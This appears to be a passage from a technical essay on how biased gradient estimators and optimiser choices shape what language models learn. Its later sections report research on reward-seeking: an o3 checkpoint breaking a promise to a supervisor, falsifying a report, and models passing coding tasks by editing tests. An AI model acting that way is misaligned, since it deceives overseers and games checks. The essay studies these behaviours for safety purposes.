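With M = 1, the factor in front is 1, so the hidden objective is ordinary average accuracy. As M grows, the objective approaches the average of log p. With eight answers per question, the factor is 3.9 times as large at a success rate of 1% as at 50%, compared with 50 times for log p. Changing the number of samples to suit the hardware therefore also changes the objective. GRPO's hidden objective, the average of 2 arcsin(√p), is also only approximate when there are few answers per question. Dividing by the variance of the rewards instead of their standard deviation would make the objective roughly the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

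*SPEED-RL* (2025) integrates the expected update of a method that filters questions, and also obtains a function of the success rate p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also work in reverse, deriving the weights from a chosen function of p. They analyse a rule, close to one used to train the model Kimi 1.5, that multiplies GRPO's update by the share of wrong answers so that hard questions count for more. Its objective is arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). The second term is largest at p = ½, so maximising it alone would leave half the answers wrong, but the sum increases up to p = 1.

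Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain accuracy. A model that could answer every question correctly every time would maximise all of them. The choice of objective matters when the model can't do that, or when training stops early, because improving more on one question then means improving less on another.

### What AdamW minimises

Traditional weight decay adds a penalty λ|w|²/2 to the loss, which adds λw to the gradient. Decoupled weight decay leaves the loss unchanged and subtracts ηλw from the parameters at each step. The two are identical with SGD but differ with Adam, which rescales the penalty term along with the rest of the gradient, so parameters with large gradients decay less. AdamW uses the decoupled version, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models.

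Suppose the loss is ½(w − t)² and λ is 0.1. The penalised loss has its minimum at t/1.1, which is 4.5 for t = 5 and 18.2 for t = 20. Without noise, Adam's step is close to η times the sign of the gradient, while AdamW's weight decay pulls w toward zero by η × 0.1w. The decay is smaller than the sign term while w is below 10, so AdamW reaches w = 5 without shrinkage when t = 5, but stops at w = 10 when t = 20.

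Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved this in general for full-batch training. If AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the original loss under the constraint that every parameter lies between −1/λ and 1/λ. At a KKT point, no small move allowed by the constraint lowers the loss to first order. If the loss is convex, the point is the constrained minimum. The proof requires step sizes that never increase but have an infinite sum, and a running average of squared gradients with at least as long a memory as the running average of gradients. Xie and Li give an example in which the memory condition fails and AdamW converges to a different point.

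The proof starts from the fact that a sign step with decay is a step towards a corner of the allowed box. Rearranging the update gives

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ(−sign(∇L)/λ),

and −sign(∇L)/λ is the corner where a straight-line approximation of the loss is lowest. This is the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical algorithm for constrained problems.

Minibatch noise makes the point where AdamW settles depend on the batch size as well as on λ. In the example with t = 5, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the gradient makes Adam divide the gradient by at least 10. The average step becomes much smaller than η, so decay balances it earlier, and with small steps w settles near 2.5 instead of 5. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), which analyses AdamW with noisy gradients, also notes that AdamW's limit need not be a stationary point of the loss.

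Other optimisers have their own hidden constraints. In Muon, decoupled weight decay limits the factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, again to 1/λ. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) derives this limit by showing that any point where the optimiser comes to rest is a stationary point of a regularised objective.

The constraint doesn't seem to be the reason decay is useful. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies decay only to parameters that the optimiser's own step is already shrinking. In the example with t = 20, w then reaches 20. The researchers prove that, for several standard optimisers in the limit of small steps, training approaches stationary points of the original loss. Among equally good minima, decay still moves the parameters towards smaller values. In language models with 338 million parameters, this variant reached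 a lower validation loss than ordinary decay with the optimisers AdamW, Muon and Lion. The gains generally continued up to 2 billion parameters, although the researchers kept the settings of the ordinary version.

### A policy gradient that is not a gradient

In reinforcement learning, a common update can fail the symmetry test. The exact gradient of the discounted return, with discount factor γ, is the average of

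Σₜ γᵗ Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ),

where Q is the discounted reward that follows from taking action Aₜ in state Sₜ. Most programs keep the discounting inside Q but drop the outer factor γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, that factor would reduce the weight of a decision at step 500 to 0.7%, although most developers care about late decisions as much as early ones. The result is neither the gradient of the discounted return nor that of the undiscounted one. In 2014 Philip Thomas asked whether it was the gradient of something else.

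Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that in general it is not. Their example has two states and two parameters. In the first state, the policy continues to the second state with probability σ(θ₁), where σ is the logistic function, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state, it earns a reward of 1 with probability σ(θ₂) and otherwise gets nothing. Without the outer factor, the average update is

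F = (γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)).

The derivative of the first component with respect to θ₂ is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁ is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). They differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is positive everywhere when γ is below 1, so no function has this gradient, even in a small region.

We can see the contradiction by adding up the update along two paths between the same points. Let γ be 0.9, and raise both probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. If the first probability rises before the second, the total is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.588. If the second rises before the first, it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.552. If the update were the gradient of some objective, both totals would equal the increase in that objective, so they would have to match.

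F still trains the policy well in this example, even though it is not the gradient of any objective. The undiscounted return is σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), and F is its gradient with the first component multiplied by γ. Dropping the outer factor is therefore equivalent to climbing the undiscounted return with a slightly smaller step size for θ₁, so both probabilities rise towards 1, which is the best policy.

### Training towards the worst policy

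In Nota and Thomas's other main example, following the wrong gradient leads to a poor policy. One parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B in every state, and the discount factor γ is 0. In the first state, the reward is 1 for A and −1 for B. Every episode then reaches a second state, where the reward is −2 for A and +2 for B. Choosing A in the second state leads to a further reward of 100, and choosing B leads to one of −100. Always choosing A is best under both the discounted objective, where its return is 1 because only the first reward counts, and the undiscounted objective, where its return is 99.

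The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), because Q excludes the 100 that comes later. The sum is −2p(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so exact average updates push p towards 0. The returns approach −1 and −99, the lowest possible under each objective.

This example has only one parameter, so its update is a gradient. Its hidden objective is −2p, and maximising that means avoiding the better action. A developer therefore can't use the symmetry test alone to judge whether an update is safe, since the harmless two-parameter example fails it and this one passes.

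A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist for values such as 0.99. To build one, we can put 100 steps between the first choice and the second, and another 500 before the large reward. The first choice then contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update, as before, and the second contributes about −2.7p(1 − p), so p still falls. Following the gradient of either return would raise p. The example also needs one parameter to control several states, as happens in neural networks, which share their parameters across all states.

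### Raising the discount factor

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) shows that the undiscounted return equals the sum of d(s)V(s) over all states, where V is the discounted value and d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus 1 − γ times the expected number of later visits to s. By the product rule, the gradient of this sum has one term for the change in V and another for the change in d. The usual update is only the first term, so it is a semi-gradient of the undiscounted return, much like TD learning, which treats its target as fixed. In the example with γ = 0, the missing term contains the policy's effect on whether the episode reaches the reward of 100 or the loss of 100.

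The missing term is at most a constant times 1 − γ, so Nota proposes raising γ towards 1 as the step size shrinks. For example, update number i could use a step size of 1/i and a discount factor of 1 − 1/i, which reaches 0.99 after 100 updates and 0.9999 after 10,000. Nota proves that the gradient of the undiscounted return then converges to zero. This guarantees only a stationary point, although Nota's conclusion refers to convergence to the optimal policy. The theorem also assumes a bound on the derivative of log π that standard networks rarely satisfy, as Nota acknowledges. Raising γ also brings back some of the noise that discounting removes.

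Avoiding that noise is only part of the reason the biased update does well in practice. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained PPO without the outer factor on simulated robots and measured the undiscounted return. With the learning rate tuned for each setting and results averaged over 30 runs, the best discount factor for the learned values was always below 1. When they gave the value network extra sampled transitions, which should have reduced noise, performance with γ = 1 dropped significantly in four of six tasks. They suggest that values over a long horizon are harder for a network to represent.

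Leaving out the outer discount factor can also help when the goal is the discounted return itself. One proposed explanation is that the network learns better features from late transitions. The exact gradient, which keeps the factor, did better in environments where the reward changed sign after a certain step, making late experience a poor guide to early decisions.

In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that the biased update reaches the best policy when every state has its own parameters and episodes can start in any state. A state's weight then affects only how fast the choices in that state improve. They also worked out which update is faster late in training, assuming equal step sizes and one best action per state. The ratio of the biased update's remaining error to the exact update's equals the average,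 over the states, of each state's share of visits with discounting divided by its share without, both under the best policy.

Suppose there are two states, and the later one accounts for 20% of visits, or 10% after discounting. The average of 0.9/0.8 and 0.1/0.2 is 0.81, so the biased update leaves 19% less error than the exact one. If the later state accounts for 80% of visits, or 60% after discounting, the average is 1.375 and the exact update is faster. The bias therefore helps when discounting would further reduce the weight of a state that is already rare. In experiments with neural networks, the biased update often learned faster at low discount factors, though not always, and the two updates became more alike as γ approached 1. Both used the same learning rate, so tuning each separately might change the comparison.

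Leaving out the factor can be harmful, as the example with one shared parameter shows. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) describes leaving it out as not harmful, which is reasonable for many benchmarks.

### Errors in widely cited papers

Nota and Thomas also examined the papers and code behind all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library (A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO). All eight leave out the outer factor, and only one of the papers points this out.

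The A3C and ACKTR papers wrongly present an expression without the factor as the gradient of the expected discounted return. The SAC paper states that such updates optimise average reward instead, but the analysis it cites supports this only for tasks that never end, and only under a particular condition. Two more papers give the exact gradient but then use an update without the factor, and don't explain how the two relate. Nota and Thomas judged a sixth paper misleading but not strictly false.

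In their revision of October 2026, the theorem covers only the average update with fresh data, exact values and no other modifications. PPO and TRPO build a new surrogate objective for every batch, and that objective has a gradient while the batch stays fixed, but the theorem is about what happens as the policy changes and new data replace the old. SAC is also outside the theorem because it adds a bonus for randomness and reuses old data. So the result doesn't prove that any of the eight complete algorithms lacks an objective, but it does invalidate the papers' usual justification.

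### Converging without an objective

An update can be reliable without being the gradient of any objective, and TD learning is the best-known example. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to state 1, and a table stores a prediction for each. The update for state 1 depends on the prediction for state 2, but the update for state 2 depends on the prediction for state 3, not state 1. The Jacobian of the update is therefore not symmetric, so the update is not a gradient, but the predictions still converge to the true values.

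In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a much more general result. If predictions are linear in the parameters and the data come from the policy under evaluation, TD learning converges with probability one. Its final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that such predictions could achieve, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. This bound is loose, since the factor is 100 when γ is 0.99, but it limits the error in the values, which developers want to be accurate. The policy-gradient update without its outer factor can lead to the worst policy, so it has no comparable guarantee.

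Liu and Olshevsky explain why the asymmetry is harmless here in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020). The average update at w is −B(w − w\*), where w\* is the solution and B is a fixed matrix. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose entries change sign when rows and columns are swapped. The antisymmetric part moves w at right angles to the line from w\* to w, so for small steps it rotates w around the solution without changing the distance. The symmetric part is the gradient of a bowl-shaped quadratic function and moves w towards the solution. Proofs about gradient descent that track the distance to the solution therefore carry over with little change. *Closing the gap between SVRG and TD-SVRG with Gradient Splitting* (2022) warns that many other properties of gradients do not carry over.

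The antisymmetric part vanishes if the policy makes every transition as often as its reverse, for example when two states lead to each other. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018) covers this case.

These guarantees require linear predictions and data from the policy being evaluated. In the earlier example with predictions w and 2w, the data came from only one of the two transitions, and w grew without limit. Because that example has a single parameter, its update is exact gradient descent on an objective, −½(2γ − 1)w², but this objective has no minimum when γ is above ½.

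## Can the written loss predict what a model will learn?

When people say that a model "optimises its loss", they may mean that training lowers the loss, that training reaches the lowest possible loss, or that the trained model pursues a low loss or a high reward as a goal. These claims need different evidence, and a wrong gradient affects each differently.

### Lowering a loss, minimising it and pursuing it

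A program can record the stated loss during training, so we can easily check whether it falls. Small enough steps lower the loss as long as the average update is less than 90 degrees from the exact gradient. In the example with zeros and tens, per-sample clipping broke that condition, and training raised the stated loss.

Reaching the optimum is difficult even with the exact gradient, for which theory usually guarantees only convergence to a stationary point. In reinforcement learning, performance may rise and fall throughout a run. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in unstable runs the last policy can be considerably worse than the best one visited. A wrong gradient can also change where training settles, and training for longer doesn't correct that.

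Even if training reached the optimum exactly, we could not infer the model's goal from the written loss. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a level and learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both policies collect the same coins during training, so their expected reward is the same, and calculating it exactly can't distinguish them. A biased gradient may change which policy training finds, but removing the bias doesn't add the information needed to tell them apart.

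A model that pursues reward may still behave exactly as its developers intended. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking (earning high reward through unintended actions) from reward-seeking (reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it). A game-playing agent that made its boat spin in circles hacked its reward, though it had no concept of reward. A language model seeks reward without hacking it if it decides against cheating on a test only because a grader would probably notice.

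### Loss, updates or starting model?

The best argument for predicting a model's behaviour from the written loss is that very different update rules often produce similar models. On CIFAR-10, full-batch training with a penalty matched SGD to within 0.02 points. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen et al. found similar regularity across 13 language models and 10 algorithms. The dominant part of the parameter change evolved linearly during training, so they could extrapolate the final update from an early part of the run. This made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

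If ten algorithms follow such similar paths, their differences may matter little for reasoning scores. However, Yuchen et al. made their forecasts from the early updates of each run, not from its loss. Reasoning scores are also close to what the reward measures, so they are a poor test of whether the loss predicts everything else about the model.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues for looking at the updates to predict what an agent will learn. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimiser if it chose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. But in a policy-gradient method, the reward is a number that the training program uses to scale an update, which strengthens whatever computation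 led to the rewarded action. The network need not receive or represent this number, so the agent may learn to pursue pizza instead of reward.

On this view, the written loss matters only through the updates it produces. That fits cases where the updates don't match the written loss, such as a KL penalty that appears in the loss but has an average gradient of zero, or a model that changes under random rewards. Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, in which the training algorithm doesn't plan using a model of the environment. Critics reply that the network may still learn to plan, and that it could plan to get reward. Pretraining also exposes a language model to text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's argument shows only that a model need not pursue reward, so a model still might.

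Other researchers think the starting model and its training data matter more than the loss or the update rule. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces sometimes, and Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect among such behaviours. Suppose a model uses strategy A in 9% of its answers and strategy B in 1%. Both earn a reward of 1, and the remaining 90% of answers earn nothing. If each strategy has its own adjustable score, the exact gradient for that score is the strategy's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.1. The gradient is 0.081 for A and 0.009 for B, so A's lead grows even though both strategies earn the same reward.

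The update rule also matters in this example. A rule that multiplied each strategy's probability by a factor depending only on its reward would keep the ratio of A to B at nine to one. When strategies earn the same reward, which one the model learns depends on both the starting model and the update rule.

A good starting model doesn't guarantee a good trained model, though. According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, training leaves a model's motivations more underspecified than anything else about it. Instruction tuning gives the model an assistant's character, but that character can drift during reinforcement learning in ways that are hard to predict.

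### Selection among motives

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine these views by asking which motives lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions and may be active only in some situations. Selection increases or decreases a pattern's influence, which they define as the degree to which the AI's actions would have been different without it (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*).

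A model that pursues reward, one with a collection of habits for particular situations, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all act in ways that training reinforces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting high reward in the current episode is only one of several similar motives that training could favour, and that these motives carry different risks.

A biased gradient changes which patterns training selects. For example, under GRPO's length bias, a habit that leads to long wrong answers fades more slowly than one that leads to short wrong answers. To apply the selection model, a developer therefore needs to know the actual update as well as the reward.

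The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives two reasons for caution. Models that behave almost identically in training may act very differently in deployment if their motives differ. The selection model also leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues measured whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow its grader. They used checkpoints (saved versions) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. A model that follows its grader usually behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader.

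Researchers trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents describing a grader that rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on the same story with the preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of memos, news articles and other texts that never showed an AI acting on these preferences. If each copy then shows more of the behaviour its grader supposedly rewards than the other copy does, the model is sensitive to what it thinks the grader rewards.

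In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The 87% rate was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw the documents, so the difference came mostly from the copy that learned the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. Another test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

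The researchers also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and trained 36 altered copies of each of four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, although the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. This difference is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better.

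Training on tasks that reward cheating had a larger effect. Redwood Research had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. Averaged across the three authorities that Højmark and colleagues set against the grader, gpt-oss-120b's shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 points to 15.

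The o3 evidence comes from a single training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Training with checkable rewards therefore does not always produce reward-seeking, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why it did not appear in Olmo 3.

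Højmark and colleagues did not vary the update rule. Their explanation depends only on the reward, because following the grader is a good strategy in almost any environment and any method that makes high-scoring answers more likely could reinforce it. Comparing early and late checkpoints from one run can't show whether a different estimator would have strengthened or weakened the tendency.

### One reward, different habits

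Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an equation that shows where the estimator enters. Let s be a score for some trait of an answer, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average score over the model's answers. Let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the same answer always gets the same score, then

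change in T = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, the average of the product minus the product of the averages. If 20% of answers flatter the user and an update makes those answers 10% more likely on average, T rises by 0.02. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The trait need not cause the reward. It spreads if it tends to occur in the answers that become more likely.

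Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a group-relative policy gradient on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggestion, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, then tested whether the model followed wrong ones. When 10% or 25% of the training suggestions were right, the suggestions had almost no influence on the model by the end. When half were right, one of three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Two of three runs did at 75%, and two of three at 90%.

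The covariance accounted for these changes almost exactly, with an average error below 0.016 in every condition. It did equally well on a larger model with 15 internal features (directions in the network's activity), where the predicted and measured changes over 20 updates had a correlation of 0.98. To keep the scores fixed, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, a restriction that may be impractical in a full-scale run.

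Still, nobody can calculate ω before taking the update, and Soubki and colleagues say the equation accounts for an update's effect afterward rather than forecasting it. In their experiments, models trained with the same reward, update rule and share of correct suggestions sometimes learned opposite habits, so a developer could not have predicted the result of a single run from the loss or the update rule.

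The equation also implies that two estimators can make different traits more common under the same reward. Suppose a model answers seven questions, and each question has one parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer. The model answers six hard questions correctly 10% of the time, and only its correct answers to them contain code. It answers the seventh, easier question correctly half the time, and only its wrong answers to that one contain code.

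A small step along the exact gradient raises each success rate in proportion to (p(1 − p))², which is 0.0081 for each hard question and 0.0625 for the easier one. The total use of code changes in proportion to 6 × 0.0081 − 0.0625 = −0.014. GRPO, with many answers per question and no ratio clipping, divides each update by √(p(1 − p)). The increases in success rate are then proportional to 0.027 and 0.125, and the use of code changes in proportion to 6 × 0.027 − 0.125 = +0.037. Both methods improve accuracy on every question, but the exact gradient makes code rarer at first, while GRPO makes it more common.

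If training continues until every answer is correct, both methods end up using code on the six hard questions and not on the easier one. The written reward is then enough to predict the result exactly, because only one result earns the full reward. The choice of estimator matters when training stops early or when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, and both situations are common in language models.

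Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when training should favour reward-seeking, and proposes that more varied training makes this more likely. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

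If training divides its updates among 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets about a hundredth of the updates, while a strategy that works everywhere can gain from all of them. This prediction is based on the environments, but the estimator could change the strength of the effect. GRPO gives extra weight to tasks that the model rarely solves, so the model would learn a general strategy that helps mainly on those tasks faster than it would under the exact gradient.

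Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Soubki and colleagues traced a change in a model's goals to bias in the gradient. The evidence that gradient bias affects what models learn is about habits, such as answer length. To test whether it also affects goals, researchers would need to train models with the same reward but different gradient estimators, then give each model a test like the one Højmark and colleagues used.

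### Choosing where a network learns

Developers can also bias the gradient deliberately to control where in a network something is learned. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) does this by giving each training example a set of weights, one for each connection in the computation. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass multiplies the gradient by these weights. Most of them are either 0, which blocks the gradient, or 1, which lets it through. A program can block the gradient with a stop-gradient operation.

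Suppose a model's output is (a₁ + b₁)x₁ + (a₂ + b₂)x₂. General texts have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, chemistry texts have x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and the correct output is always 1. The a weights form one region of the network and the b weights another. If all four weights start at zero, training with the exact gradient brings each to 0.5. If general texts may update only the a weights and chemistry texts only the b weights, training ends with a₁ = 1, b₂ = 1 and the other two weights at 0.

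The routed and ordinary models both reach zero loss, but deleting region b removes only chemistry from the routed model, while it halves both outputs of the ordinary model. The routed update is not the gradient of any loss, because a₂ affects the update of b₂ but b₂ does not affect the update of a₂. It still reaches the minimum of the written loss, which does not measure whether chemistry can be removed separately.

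Cloud and colleagues used the method to divide a network's internal representation into interpretable parts and to remove a capability by deleting the region that had learned it. They also used it to oversee a reinforcement learner by keeping different behaviours in different modules. The method worked even when they could label only part of the data.

The chemistry example shows why incomplete labels may be enough. If half the chemistry texts have no label and update both regions, b₂ learns twice as fast as a₂, and training ends with b₂ = ⅔ and a₂ = ⅓. Deleting region b then removes two-thirds of the chemistry. If only a tenth of the texts lack labels, deleting region b removes 91%.

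Real texts are harder to separate. A chemistry text also teaches grammar, so sending its whole gradient to one region may store some grammar there. Deleting that region would then damage other abilities. Someone must also decide in advance which examples belong together. That is easier for chemistry than for a motive such as reward-seeking, which may produce the same answers as the motive the developer wants.

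### Checks a developer can run

A developer can compare the actual update with an exact gradient on a small model. One simulation by Soubki and colleagues used 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, few enough to calculate every average exactly. The comparison should use the real training code, since several of the biases in language-model training came from the code, not the published formula. Averaging over many batches separates bias from noise. If single-batch estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 400 has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a bias of 0.2 would be obvious.

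A penalty needs its own check because its value may look right while its gradient is wrong. The developer can train with several penalty strengths, including zero, and measure the quantity that the penalty is supposed to limit. For example, strengthening a penalty meant to keep the model close to a reference model should reduce the KL divergence between them. If the divergence stays the same or grows, the penalty isn't working.

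To find out whether the estimator affects behaviour, the developer should keep the reward, starting model and data fixed and change only the update rule. Because one rule may learn faster, the developer should compare the models at equal reward as well as after equal numbers of updates. The comparison also needs many seeds. If a habit appears in half the runs with one estimator and 90% with another, detecting the difference reliably takes about 20 runs of each, by a standard calculation. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training instead of only at the end, which would also catch habits that appear and later fade.

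Developers should publish the update rule along with the loss. A useful description would include every stop-gradient, how advantages are normalised, which model the clipping ratios are measured against, and whether the KL estimate enters the reward or the loss. It should also give the number of answers per question, which can change the objective the updates actually optimise.
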